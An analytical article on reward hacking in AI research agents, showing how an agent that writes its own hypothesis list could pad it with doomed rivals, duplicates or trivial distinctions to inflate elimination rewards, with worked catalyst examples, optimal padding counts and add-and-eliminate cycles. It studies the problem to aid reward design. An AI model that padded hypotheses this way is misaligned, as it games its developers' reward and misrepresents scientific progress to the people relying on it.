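# Hypothesis Proliferation as Reward Hacking When One AI Agent Proposes Rivals and Designs the Experiments

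## The experiment loop and the reward for eliminating rivals

An AI research agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that does part of a scientific investigation on its own. It may propose explanations for an observation, choose experiments to distinguish between them, run those experiments in simulation or on laboratory hardware, and revise its conclusions. Many developers train agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a higher score, so they must decide what to score. One option is an elimination reward, meaning any score that rises when an experiment rules out competing explanations or reduces the uncertainty over them.

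Rewarding an agent for eliminating rival hypotheses can lead to hypothesis proliferation. If the agent also writes the list of hypotheses, it can add some that are easy to rule out and earn rewards for ruling them out. Hypotheses that raise the reward without helping to answer the original question are padding. This concern is derived from the scoring formulas and from analogy with other failures of reward design. No known experiment shows an agent flooding its own list to earn elimination rewards.

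In an invented example, a catalyst in a laboratory reactor loses activity after 40 hours. Hypothesis A is that its metal particles have grown together, leaving less surface for the reaction. Hypothesis B is that sulphur in the feed has poisoned it. Equipment faults, such as a leaking valve, a drifting temperature sensor or a stuck flow controller, are easy to propose as further explanations, but a log already on file rules them all out.

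### One turn of the loop

A turn begins with the hypothesis list, the explicit set of candidate explanations included in the experiment's count. Each entry is a rival of the others. Suppose for now that the list contains only A and B.

The next step is to give each rival a prior, which is its probability before the experiment. A chemist with no reason to favour either A or B would give each 0.5. For the experiment, the agent decides to examine the spent catalyst under an electron microscope. It assumes that enlarged particles would appear nine times in ten if A is true and one time in ten if B is true.

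The image shows enlarged particles. The agent updates using Bayes' rule, multiplying each hypothesis's prior by the probability of this result under that hypothesis, then rescaling the products so that they add up to 1. The products are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for A and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for B. Rescaling gives posteriors of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, which become the priors for the next turn.

In the last step, the scorer calculates the reward using a measure of uncertainty, usually entropy, which comes from Claude Shannon's information theory. Entropy is the sum of each probability multiplied by its base-2 logarithm, with the sign reversed, and is measured in bits. Two rivals at 0.5 each give 1 bit, and two rivals at 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.47, so the microscope image removed 0.53 bits. A simple elimination reward would be proportional to that reduction, though other formulas exist and the differences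 between them matter.

An agent has to choose its experiment before it knows the result, so it uses expected information gain. This is the average reduction in uncertainty over the listed hypotheses, with each possible result weighted by its probability. In the catalyst case, the two possible images are equally likely and either one would leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the expected gain is also 0.53 bits. If A and B predict the same weight for the catalyst, weighing it has an expected gain of zero.

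Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in their survey *Optimal experimental design*, point out that an experiment reduces entropy on average, but not necessarily for every result. Suppose the agent runs a second, independent test of the same reliability, and this one favours B. The probabilities return to 0.5 each, and the entropy rises from 0.47 to 1 bit. A reward based on realised reduction would penalise the agent by 0.53 bits for a good experiment, whose expected gain was about 0.21 bits. A scorer can avoid this penalty by rewarding either the expected gain or how far the probabilities moved in either direction. The standard measure of that movement, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative, and its average over all results equals the expected gain.

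These numbers depend on two further conditions. When the uncertainty is over a list of models, as Huan and colleagues note, the calculation assumes that the true one is on the list. If carbon deposits had in fact covered the catalyst, the same arithmetic would still leave the agent 90% confident in a false explanation. The common fix is to add a catch-all entry that holds some probability for "none of the listed hypotheses". The second condition is that the uncertainty being measured is about what the experimenter wants to know. In an example from the survey, an experimenter may place one sensor in a field where a substance drifts and spreads from an unknown source. The best position for locating the source differs markedly from the best position for predicting the concentration at some later time and place. Similarly, a chemist deciding whether to buy cleaner feed gas needs to distinguish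 A from B, and information about valves doesn't help with that.

### Why anyone would pay for elimination

In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses*, a lecture that *Science* printed in 1890, Chamberlin compared a researcher with a favourite theory to a doting parent, who notices the facts that fit and overlooks those that do not. He proposed that scientists consider several hypotheses at once so that they would not become attached to one. He asked for every "rational" explanation and every "tenable" hypothesis, but a fault already ruled out by the log is not tenable. He also recognised that several explanations could be true together, and attributed the basins of the Great Lakes to a combination of old river valleys, glacial digging and a sagging crust. The particles in the catalyst may likewise have grown while sulphur was poisoning them, but an agent rewarded only for eliminating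 rivals has little reason to find that out.

Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, made the habit into a procedure. A scientist devises alternative hypotheses, designs an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude one or more of them, carries it out cleanly, and then repeats the process with finer hypotheses about whatever remains. Platt, a biophysicist, thought this routine explained why molecular biology and high-energy physics were moving so much faster than other fields. He also recommended that scientists test any experiment they hear described by asking themselves what hypothesis it disproves. A reward for eliminating hypotheses comes close to automating that test.

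Platt, however, wanted short lists of hypotheses. He quotes the physicist Leo Szilard, who told a conference in 1958 that there were "only about 5 different ways, not 50" that proteins could possibly be made, and that a few experiments would separate them. The speed came from thinking hard enough to keep the list short. Platt's evidence was mostly admiring portraits of successful laboratories. *Strong Inference: rationale or inspiration?*, a later assessment, records the article's wide following from ecology to psychology, but also severe criticism of it for idealising its model fields and for its shaky account of history. The method is sensible, but there is rather thin support for the claim that excluding hypotheses is what makes a science fast.

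The rule can be quantified with an existing measure, now called expected information gain. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, used Shannon's work to derive a measure of how much an experimenter learns from an experiment, given a prior that represents what they already knew. Lindley intended it for experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. According to Huan and colleagues, criteria of this kind were largely intractable half a century ago, but faster computers and better algorithms have since made them practical.

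Training provides a more mundane reason. A reward for the final answer alone is sparse, meaning that it arrives only once, after many questions and updates, and gives little indication of which step deserved the credit. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, studied how such a reward affects agents that must ask for the information they need. In one of their tasks, MediQ, the agent questions a simulated patient and then chooses from a fixed set of answers to a medical question. In another, it infers a user's hidden preferences by asking for comparisons between pairs of items. In both, the reward rose over training while the informativeness of the agent's questions stalled or declined.

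To test how much the agents relied on patients' answers, Zou and colleagues replaced every patient reply in MediQ with the word "Unknown". This cut the score from 41.25 to 30.50 before training and from 61.00 to 55.50 after it, a drop about half as large. A measure of how firmly the agent held to its first judgement rose from 78.7 to 92.8. Zou and colleagues call this condition information self-locking, and they trace it to weak questioning and weak updating, each of which holds back the other. An agent that updates badly gains nothing from good questions, so training does not reinforce them, and an agent that asks poor questions gets little evidence on which to practise updating. When they kept the questions the same and handed the updating to a hand-written rule or a stronger model, informative questions tracked the reward much more closely.

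Their fix was to mark individual steps as helpful or unhelpful, for instance by whether a question drew out new information, and to shift credit towards the helpful ones without changing the final reward. On one version of the preference task, marking only the questions raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 24 to 46. The trained models were all small, between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the size of the effect may not carry over to the largest systems. Still, this is decent evidence that developers can benefit from rewarding agents for gathering information during a task. The tasks supplied the possible answers and the agents could not add any, so the results are not evidence about padding.

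Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that an autonomous system needs a lasting record of its beliefs, where it can add hypotheses, revise its confidence in each, and choose the next experiment by expected information gain. They cite an evaluation by Ríos-García and colleagues of more than 25,000 agent runs, in which agents ignored evidence in 68% of the traces and revised their beliefs in response to a refutation in only 26% of cases. Such results give developers an obvious reason to reward agents for refutations. Bisht and colleagues propose expected information gain only as a way to choose experiments, but a developer could easily turn it into a training reward. Under their proposal, the same agents could both add hypotheses and update the beliefs about them.

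### Reward hacking and the conflict of roles

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve, or that harm, what its designers wanted it to measure. The standard example is a program that learned to circle and collect bonus items in a boat-racing video game instead of finishing the course.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It distinguishes the true reward function, which expresses what the designer wants, from the proxy, which the agent tries to increase. The pair is hackable if switching from one policy (a complete rule for how to act) to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

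Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three equally important rooms. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 while cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0, even though the second leaves more of the house clean. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom but forgets the kitchen, a higher score never means fewer clean rooms, because losing the kitchen can at most cancel the gain from one rewarded room.

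Very few proxies are unhackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense. They prove that if the agent may choose among all policies, including randomised ones, two rewards can be unhackable only when one of them is constant and so ranks no policy above another. Calling a reward hackable therefore means only that some change of policy would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward, whether or not any agent will find it. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a different definition. They begin with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving, and call it hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as the less strict definition.

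In the catalyst case, the true reward is progress in explaining why activity fell, and the proxy is the uncertainty removed from the list. One agent might examine A and B under the microscope, while another writes down a dozen equipment faults and checks them against the log. If the reward formula gives more to the second agent, the two rewards rank the policies in opposite orders, which is enough to meet Skalse and colleagues' definition. Laidlaw and colleagues' standard also requires showing that the agent with the highest elimination reward leaves the chemist worse off than ordinary laboratory practice would have, perhaps because it spent the budget on valves and left A and B untested.

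The gap comes from a conflict of roles. The proposer writes the list of hypotheses, the designer chooses the experiment, and the scorer weights the rivals and computes the reward. Experimental design theory assumes the list is finished before the designer starts. Huan and colleagues start from a given set of models and explicitly assume that the prior does not depend on the design. Under those assumptions, a designer can raise the expected gain only by finding a better experiment, but a designer who is also the proposer can change the hypothesis list, which is an input to the reward. An agent that already has the reactor log in its files can add a stuck flow controller to the list in one step and earn reward for ruling it out in the next.

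## How the length of the hypothesis list changes the score

An agent's reward for ruling out a stuck flow controller depends on the scoring rule. A developer could reward the number of rivals eliminated, the fraction of the list eliminated, the realised drop in entropy, the realised change in belief (the Kullback–Leibler, or KL, divergence), or the expected information gain. The length of the list affects all five, though some are much easier to inflate than others.

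A doomed rival is a hypothesis that its author already has good reason to expect to fail, such as the equipment faults that the reactor log rules out. Suppose the agent adds k such faults to a list containing only A (grown particles) and B (sulphur poisoning), and the scorer gives every entry the same prior, 1/(k + 2). The agent can then read the log, which rules out all k faults and leaves A and B equally probable, or run a decisive test, a cleaner version of the microscope work that always gives one result if A is true and the other if B is true. The catalyst arithmetic that follows is illustrative and doesn't come from a published source.

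### What the log earns under each rule

If the developer rewards each elimination equally, reading the log earns k and the decisive test earns 1. The weights don't affect the reward, so the agent gets credit for ruling out every fault even if the scorer considers all of them nearly impossible.

Even if the score is the fraction of hypotheses eliminated, which can never exceed 1, padding the list raises the score for reading the log and lowers it for the decisive test. When k faults are added to the two original hypotheses, reading the log eliminates k of the k + 2 entries, which is 0.75 of the list with six faults and 0.94 with thirty. The decisive test eliminates half of the original two-entry list, but only an eighth of the list once six faults are added.

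Under the entropy rule, a list of n equally likely entries has log2(n) bits of entropy. Reading the log leaves only A and B, so the entropy falls from log2(k + 2) bits to 1, and the agent earns log2((k + 2)/2) bits. That is 2 bits with six faults, 3 with fourteen and 4 with thirty. On the original list, the agent earns 1 bit for running the decisive test. With six faults listed, an agent that reads the log and then runs the decisive test earns 3 bits in total, against 1 bit for an agent that never listed them, although both finish knowing the same thing about the catalyst. In general, an agent that ends up certain earns exactly the entropy of the list it started with, whatever route it took.

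When all n hypotheses start with equal weight, as they do here, the KL divergence equals log2(n) minus the remaining entropy. This is the same as the entropy drop, so both rules give the same figures. KL avoids the entropy rule's penalty for surprising results, but with equal weights it still rewards the agent for adding rivals that are bound to fail.

Expected information gain behaves differently because the scorer computes it before anyone opens the log. With six faults on a list of eight, the scorer's weights imply a 0.75 probability that a fault is to blame. Suppose the log can show only "all clear" or "fault". An all-clear has a probability of 0.25 and would remove 2 bits of uncertainty. A fault has a probability of 0.75 and would remove 0.42 bits by ruling out A and B. The expected information gain is therefore 0.81 bits.

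The decisive test loses value on the same list because it provides little information if a fault is the true explanation. If each fault predicts its result at even odds, the expected gain falls from 1 bit to 0.25. A designer who maximises expected gain would run the decisive test on the short list, where the log has no expected gain, and read the log on the long one. This reversal follows from the list and its weights, so it does not require bad intent. The exact figure depends on what the faults predict. If they all predicted the same result as B, the decisive test would separate A from the seven other entries and have an expected gain of 0.54 bits, which is still less than the log's.

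The assumption about the log matters more. If its entries show which component failed, reading it can give seven results instead of two, and the expected information gain rises from 0.81 to 2.75 bits. The table gives both versions. Its figures for the decisive test assume that the faults make either result equally likely.

| Doomed rivals (k) | Log: number eliminated | Log: fraction eliminated | Log: entropy drop or KL, in bits | Log: expected gain, two answers | Log: expected gain, fault named | Decisive test: expected gain |
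|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.81 | 2.75 | 0.25 |
| 14 | 14 | 0.88 | 3 | 0.54 | 3.88 | 0.13 |
| 30 | 30 | 0.94 | 4 | 0.34 | 4.94 | 0.06 |

With two possible answers, the log's expected gain peaks at two faults and then declines, because a longer list of faults makes one of the answers increasingly predictable. The decisive test's expected gain declines faster, so the log's remains higher.

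### The cap on expected gain

The peak at 1 bit reflects a general limit. In *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Inferring Causal Structure*, Zemplenyi and Miller (2021) studied how to choose which part of a network, such as a set of interacting proteins, to manipulate next. They treat each experiment as a question that divides the possibilities into groups, as in Twenty Questions. They show that as an experimenter repeats the same experiment, the information gained approaches the entropy of the answer under current beliefs. The best yes-or-no question therefore splits the remaining probability in half.

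An experiment's expected gain cannot exceed the entropy of its result, which is at most log2(m) bits when the result has m possible values. A two-answer experiment therefore has an expected gain of at most 1 bit, even if the list has a thousand entries. This cap gives some protection to a developer who rewards an agent for the expected gain of a single two-answer experiment. An agent that padded the list with six faults and read the log would receive 0.81 bits, less than the 1 bit it could have received for the decisive test on a clean list.

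The realised score has no such cap. When the unlikely answer arrives, the same two-answer log yields 2, 3 or 4 bits under the entropy and KL rules. An agent that has already seen the log knows which answer will arrive.

Even scoring by expected gain does not protect the developer if the agent can split one experiment into many. Suppose the agent checks the six faults one at a time, and the scorer credits each check with its expected gain before seeing the result. The first check tests one of eight entries and scores 0.54 bits. After it comes back clear, the next tests one of seven and scores 0.59. The last, with only one fault left beside A and B, scores 0.92. The six checks total 4.24 bits, although the list held only 3 bits of uncertainty at the start. Each score is an average over two possible results, and the agent knows that one of them, finding a fault, will not occur. An agent without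 that knowledge would sometimes find a fault and stop early, so its total would average 2.75 bits.

### When splitting a hypothesis changes nothing

An agent can also lengthen the list by splitting an existing hypothesis into duplicates, which make the same predictions for every available experiment. For example, "the particles grew together" and "the metal grains merged" are duplicates if no test in the laboratory can distinguish them.

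Duplicates leave expected information gain unchanged as long as they share their parent's probability. The proof uses the chain rule for mutual information, which is another name for expected information gain when it measures what one quantity reveals about another. Let P be the parent hypothesis (A or B), V the particular wording or variant under that parent, and Y the result of the experiment. The chain rule divides the gain over the full list into two parts:

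I(P, V; Y) = I(P; Y) + I(V; Y | P)

The expected information gain over the long list is the sum of what we learn from the result about the parent hypothesis and what we learn about the variant once the parent is known. Duplicates of a parent predict the same results, so the second part is zero. Dividing the parent's probability among them doesn't change the prior on A and B, so the first part is the same as before the split. The expected gain over the long list therefore equals the gain over the short one.

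Zemplenyi and Miller use the same decomposition, written in entropies. They require that, given the true answer to the experiment's question, the data give no further information about the object under study. The experiment then doesn't change the uncertainty within each group, so that uncertainty cancels when they subtract the entropy after the experiment from the entropy before it.

The proof fails with equal weights, because they don't preserve the parent's probability. If the agent splits A into 16 duplicates and the scorer weights all 17 entries equally, A's total prior rises from 50% to 94% without any new evidence about catalysts. The expected gain of the decisive test therefore falls from 1 bit to 0.32 bits.

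Duplicates distort the realised entropy drop even when they properly share the original hypothesis's weight. Suppose A and B hold 0.5 each, and the agent splits A into 16 duplicates at 1/32 each. This raises the list's entropy from 1 bit to 3. If a decisive test eliminates A, only B remains, the entropy falls to zero, and the agent earns 3 bits. If the test eliminates B, the 16 equally likely and indistinguishable duplicates of A remain, with 4 bits of entropy, so the agent earns −1 bit even though it has settled the question.

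The two rewards average 1 bit, as the proof requires, so an agent that considers A and B equally likely gains nothing by splitting A. But if an agent has private evidence that makes it 90% sure the experiment will rule out A, splitting A raises its expected reward from 1 bit to 2.6 bits. The entropy rule therefore rewards an agent for splitting whichever hypothesis it expects to be ruled out.

The KL divergence is 1 bit in both cases. If A is ruled out, B's probability doubles from 0.5 to 1. If B is ruled out, the probability of each duplicate doubles from 1/32 to 1/16. The divergence is the same however many entries share the doubling. Adding duplicates that share their parent's weight therefore doesn't raise the KL score, though adding doomed rivals that brought new weight did.

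### Variants that predict different results

The second term in the chain rule is no longer zero when variants of a hypothesis predict different results. Suppose the agent replaces A with 16 versions that share A's probability, each predicting a different band of final particle sizes. If an electron microscope identifies the size band without error, and an absence of growth points to B, the expected gain is 3 bits instead of 1. The KL divergence is 5 bits when the result is a particular size band and 1 bit when it points to B, which also averages 3 bits.

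This information is real, and in some investigations the size would matter a lot. But for a chemist deciding whether to buy cleaner feed gas, it is a trivial distinction, a difference that an experiment can test but that doesn't matter to the question asked. Neither shared weights nor the KL rule removes the reward for testing it. To remove that reward, a scorer would have to group the variants into classes and reward only separating the classes, which requires judging which differences matter.

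Payró and Piermont (2024), in *Modeling the Modeler*, show where that judgement enters the mathematics. Their analyst learns people's preferences by offering them choices, and must decide which choices to offer. They start from three principles: two experiments that could reveal the same things have the same value, more precise information is never worse, and the value of learning something does not depend on what the experiment would have revealed had the truth been different. They prove that an analyst who follows these principles assigns a value to each thing she might learn and picks the experiment with the highest expected value.

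The principles do not specify those values. One choice is the negative logarithm of the prior probability of what the analyst learned, which makes the expected value equal to the expected entropy reduction. In the catalyst example, learning that the truth is either A or B then scores −log2(2/(k + 2)), the same as the log scored under the entropy and KL rules. Another choice assigns 1 to a result that settles a chosen yes-or-no question and 0 to any other result. If the question is whether sulphur poisoned the catalyst, an all-clear log scores 0, because A and B both survive.

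However, changing the value of a result does not correct the weights. Payró and Piermont take the analyst's prior as given. With six equally weighted faults, the scorer would still calculate a 75% chance that the log reveals a fault and so settles the sulphur question, and the log's expected value would therefore be 0.75.

### Why the weights follow the list

None of these formulas requires the scorer to give a doomed rival as much weight as a serious one. If the scorer kept the combined weight of all the faults at 10%, an all-clear log would score 0.15 bits under the KL rule, whether the agent listed six faults or six hundred. The decisive test would have an expected gain of 0.9 bits, against 0.47 for the two-answer log, so the designer would again choose the right experiment. Under KL, adding doomed rivals raises the score only to the extent that their combined weight grows with their number.

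Equal weights are the default for a scorer with no other information, and some automated discovery systems apply them to lists written by a language model. Human experts who set weights by judgement also tend towards equal weights, so the probabilities they assign change with how the possibilities are divided, an effect psychologists call partition dependence.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, studied a common procedure in which an analyst lists a complete set of events and asks a person for the probability of each. In five studies, the answers leaned towards equal probabilities for whatever events the analyst had listed. Two studies showed the effect for separate events and for continuous quantities. Two more found that it weakened as people knew more about the subject, and the fifth found it among leading experts in decision analysis. Fox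 and Clemen propose that people start by giving each listed event an equal share of the probability, then adjust too little for what they know.

Fox and Clemen connect this with earlier work on fault trees, diagrams of the ways a system might fail. When an experimenter removes branches from such a tree, people move too little of the removed branches' probability to the catch-all category. Earlier explanations were that named faults come to mind more easily, that the categories are ambiguous, or that people take the list as a hint about what the experimenter considers important. Fox and Clemen found that these did not fully explain their results. The finding is closely relevant to the catalyst case, where the padding consists of named equipment faults.

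Wording alone can change how people divide the possibilities. In experiments that Fox and Rottenstreich published in 2003, some participants judged the chance that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two possibilities and a starting point of 1/2. Others judged the same event, worded as the chance that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven possibilities and a starting point of 1/7. Across three questions of this kind, 49% of people given the many-way wording answered with an equal share of the longer list, such as 1/7, compared with 19% of those given the two-way wording.

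Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of these studies with 603 American participants. They preregistered their method and criteria, and each participant saw only one of the two kinds of wording. For the Sunday question, the median answer was 23.75% with the two-way wording and 15% with the seven-way wording. In another study, participants estimated the chance that the warmest day would fall on a weekday, for which counting days gives 5/7, or 71%. The many-way wording raised the median answer from 60% to 71%, which counts against the idea that such wordings simply make people give lower numbers.

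The effect persisted when participants knew something about the case. They read part of a recommendation letter for a job applicant and learned that the company would make offers to 10 of 100 applicants. Their median estimate of her chance of an offer was 70% with the two-way wording and 50% with the wording that placed her among the other applicants.

Other effects were weaker or absent. A question about a lacrosse league gave medians of 20% and 15%, and only one of the two main statistical tests detected a difference. A question about whether IBM would perform best among 30 large stocks showed no reliable difference. About 41% of participants under each wording answered close to 1/30, so perhaps most people who thought about the number of stocks did so under either wording. A final study offered a choice between $10 for certain and $50 if IBM came first. In 2003, with another company's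 stock, 23% of people took the gamble under the two-way wording and 11% under the other. In the replication, 21% and 24% did, which was not a reliable difference.

Ding and Feldman judged the replication mostly successful, with smaller effects than the original. This is good evidence that the bias towards equal weights is real, but a scorer should expect its size to vary with the question and to be smaller where the scorer knows the subject well. The studies concern weather, sport, shares and job offers, and do not measure how scientists weight competing explanations.

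Researchers have proposed several explanations for the pull. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* models a person as drawing a limited number of examples from memory or imagination and combining them with a prior that treats all the alternatives alike. With few examples the prior dominates, which would explain why ignorance strengthens the pull. *Partition–Edit–Count* (Fox and Levav, 2004) reports that when people learn that some possibilities are ruled out, they typically divide the situation into interchangeable events, remove the ones that the new information excludes, and count the rest. A scorer who worked this way would treat a list of hypotheses much as the equal-weights rule does.

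*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a judged probability as a mixture of the support for an event and a prior on which every listed event is equally likely. This model can be used to estimate how much a padding agent gains from a partial bias. Suppose, for illustration, that the equal prior makes up 30% of the mixture and that the evidence supports A and B equally and doesn't support any fault. Six faults then receive 22.5% of the total weight, and thirty receive 28.1%. Under the KL rule, an all-clear log scores 0.37 bits with six faults and 0.48 with thirty, and never more than 0.51. Under the entropy rule, it scores 1.13 bits and 1.96 bits, and the score keeps rising with the length of the list. If the developer rewards the entropy drop, a modest bias is therefore enough for an agent to score more by ruling out six rivals that were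 bound to fail than by running a decisive test on a clean list.

Financial stakes and looser answer formats do not reliably remove the bias either. The Journalist's Resource summarises research that found partition dependence in four datasets, including a market in economic forecasts and horse-race betting. Prices in the forecast market were biased towards equal probabilities for all the events, and bettors treated long shots as more likely in races with fewer horses. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports the effect even when people gave a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number, although a range lets them express ignorance.

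### Language models as scorers

In an automated loop the scorer may well be a language model, and the evidence for language models is less direct. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (2024) examined the probabilities that models assign to the next word when a prompt describes several outcomes as equally likely. Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411 gave the outcome labelled "A" a probability of 0.81 with two outcomes, 0.45 with four and 0.41 with six, when the correct values are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.17. The probability should fall as equally likely outcomes are added, so the test does not isolate partition dependence. But it stayed well above an equal share, which suggests that a scorer built on these probabilities could favour a hypothesis for its label or its place on the list.

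*Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports a closer test of whether models' probabilities obey the basic rules of probability. Exactly one of three labels applied to each item, so the probabilities of the three should have added up to 1. The models judged each label in a separate yes-or-no question. Probabilities from a model named Jev added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of 160 items. Those from Qwen3.8-27B added up to 0.71 on average. Both models also gave "one or the other" less probability than the combined total they gave its two parts when judging them separately. The gap was 0.137 for Jev and 0.041 for Qwen. If the same held for scientific hypotheses, a proposer could raise the total weight of a broad explanation by listing its parts separately.

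Rescaling the answers to add up to 1, the natural fix, did not make them match the probabilities the models assigned when choosing directly among the three labels. The average difference was 0.096 for Jev and 0.085 for Qwen. With rescaling, every added hypothesis with a positive score would also reduce the weight on A and B.

The other entries on a list can influence a model's judgement of one entry even when they are logically irrelevant to it. *Judged in Company* (2026) had models judge many items in one prompt and then regrouped the items at random. For judgements of harm and for grading, regrouping changed between 11% and 22% of the decisions made by each of the five main models, while rewording the instruction or renaming the answer fields changed at most 8.4%. For star ratings, which leave less room for doubt, regrouping changed 2.9% to 3.9%. Each item in that study received its own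 verdict, whereas rival hypotheses share a fixed total of probability. No published experiment appears to split one hypothesis on a list, keep the evidence the same, and measure how a language model redistributes probability among the entries.

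## Why an agent that writes the list gains by padding it

Most scoring rules reward longer lists, so an agent that writes its own list has a reason to lengthen it. How much it gains depends on what it adds.

Padding takes three forms: duplicates, doomed rivals and trivial distinctions. The table shows when each form raises the reward in the catalyst example. The agent considers A and B equally likely except where noted.

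| Scoring rule | Duplicates | Doomed rivals | Trivial distinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number eliminated | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fraction eliminated | Only if the agent can predict which hypothesis will fall | Yes | Yes |
| Entropy drop | Only if the agent can predict which hypothesis will fall, or the scorer weights all entries equally | Yes | Yes |
| KL divergence | Only if the scorer weights all entries equally | Yes, to the extent that they receive weight | Yes |
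| Expected information gain | No | Yes, if the log names the fault or the agent checks each fault separately | Yes |

If the agent splits A into 16 duplicates, the decisive test eliminates 16 entries when A is false and one when B is false, an average of 8.5 instead of 1. The fraction eliminated is 16/17 or 1/17, which still averages one half, so an agent rewarded for the fraction gains from splitting only if it can guess the test's result.

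Trivial distinctions raise the reward under every rule because the agent does learn something, though not what the chemist asked. *InfoPO* (2026) describes a similar risk in a training method that rewards questions whose answers change what the agent is likely to do next. An agent could ask "Could you tell me more?", receive a long reply that considerably changes its next action, and earn the reward without getting the order number it needed. The paper calls this open-question reward hacking and describes a test that compares such questions with requests for specific missing details.

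### How many rivals are worth adding

Suppose the developer pays v for each bit of entropy removed, and each added rival costs the agent c. With k doomed rivals and equal weights, an agent that reads the log makes a profit of

v · log2((k + 2)/2) − c · k

Each new rival adds less than the one before, about v/((k + 2) ln 2), where ln 2 is roughly 0.69. The agent does best to stop when that amount has fallen to c, which happens near

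k = v/(c ln 2) − 2

If c is 1% of v, the agent gains most by adding about 142 rivals. Reading the log then earns 6.17v and the rivals subtract 1.42v, for a net gain of 4.75v. The decisive test on the clean list earns only v. If c is 10% of v, the best number of rivals falls to 12 and the net gain to 1.61v, which is still more than the decisive test earns. The first doomed rival raises the list's entropy from 1 bit to 1.58 bits, so adding even one lowers the agent's net reward only if c is more than about 0.58v.

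If the developer instead pays a fixed amount p for each elimination, the profit is k(p − c), which grows with every added rival as long as p exceeds c. Paying for the fraction eliminated limits padding the most. If v is now the payment for eliminating a whole list and c is again 1% of v, profit peaks at 0.74v with 12 rivals, compared with 0.5v for the decisive test.

### Adding and eliminating in a cycle

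The limit of 142 applies to an agent that pads its list only once. After the log rules out the faults, only A and B are left on the list. The agent can then add six more doomed rivals, read another log, collect another 2 bits, and repeat.

The agent gains even more by adding one fault at a time and ruling it out before adding the next. Each fault then yields 0.58 bits, because it joins a list of only two. Adding 142 faults this way yields 83 bits instead of 6. The entropy rule then has no stopping point either, as long as each fault and its check together cost less than 0.58v.

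The cycle yields a net reward because the scorer rewards the agent when entropy falls but doesn't penalise it when its own additions raise entropy. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) analyse the same flaw in a navigation bonus. Their agent receives a bonus whenever it moves closer to a goal and no penalty when it moves away. They prove that on any route that returns to its starting point, the total bonus equals half the total movement towards and away from the goal, so it is positive unless the distance never changes. On the catalyst list, entropy goes from 1 bit to 3 and back to 1, so the total movement is 4 bits and the agent receives a reward of 2.

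Khabibullaev and Dandekar also trained agents with this bonus on two small grid mazes, one of which contained lava. In 20 runs, none learned to reach the goal, and the trained agents went in loops in almost every test episode. An episode that ran out of time earned a total bonus of 11.0 to 11.5, while reaching the goal earned at most 1. With the same distance measure and a penalty for moving away, trained agents reached the goal in 97% of final tests on the plain maze and 61% on the one with lava. The formula applies exactly to a padded list, but the training result is only an analogy, because these agents had no hypotheses to list, had no memory and saw only a small area around them.

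A reward for reducing uncertainty doesn't create this cycle if the question stays the same. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) defines uncertainty over a fixed unknown answer and shows that the gains from separate steps add up to the total reduction, so when an agent becomes confused and then recovers, its loss is subtracted from its gain. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates a more general theorem that Ng and colleagues proved in 1999. If the bonus is a properly discounted difference between the values of two states, no policy can raise its return by looping. Neither result covers padding when the scorer recalculates uncertainty over the longer list without subtracting the increase.

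A fair die gives an agent the same opportunity. According to *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), rewards for information gain are prone to "camping on a toy", and each throw of a die is worth ln 6 nats, or about 2.6 bits. Each throw creates new uncertainty, which the agent removes by looking at the die.

### What the author already knows

Better priors solve the problem only if the agent has no more information than the scorer about which rivals will be ruled out. In that case, giving equipment faults a realistic weight instead of an equal share should also make the reward for ruling them out realistic.

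Consider the KL rule and a log whose answer is certain under each hypothesis. The reward for a given answer is then −log2 of the probability that the scorer's weights assigned to it. Let q stand for those probabilities and r for the agent's own probabilities for the same answers. By a standard identity in information theory, the agent's expected reward is

H(r) + D(r‖q)

Here H(r) is the entropy of the answer under the agent's own probabilities, which is how much the agent can expect to learn. D(r‖q) is the KL divergence between the agent's probabilities and the scorer's, which is zero only when the two agree. The agent therefore receives a fair reward for what it learns, plus a bonus for whatever it already knew that the scorer's probabilities didn't reflect.

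Suppose one in four past losses of activity at this plant came from an equipment fault, so the scorer gives the faults a combined weight of 25%. That is a sensible prior for anyone who hasn't read the log. An agent that has read it learns nothing by reading it again, so H(r) is zero, but it still earns 0.42 bits when the log shows no fault. Expected information gain has the same weakness, because it would give the agent 0.81 bits if calculated from the scorer's weights. To remove the unearned reward, the scorer would have to know what was in the log and cut the faults' weight to nearly zero.

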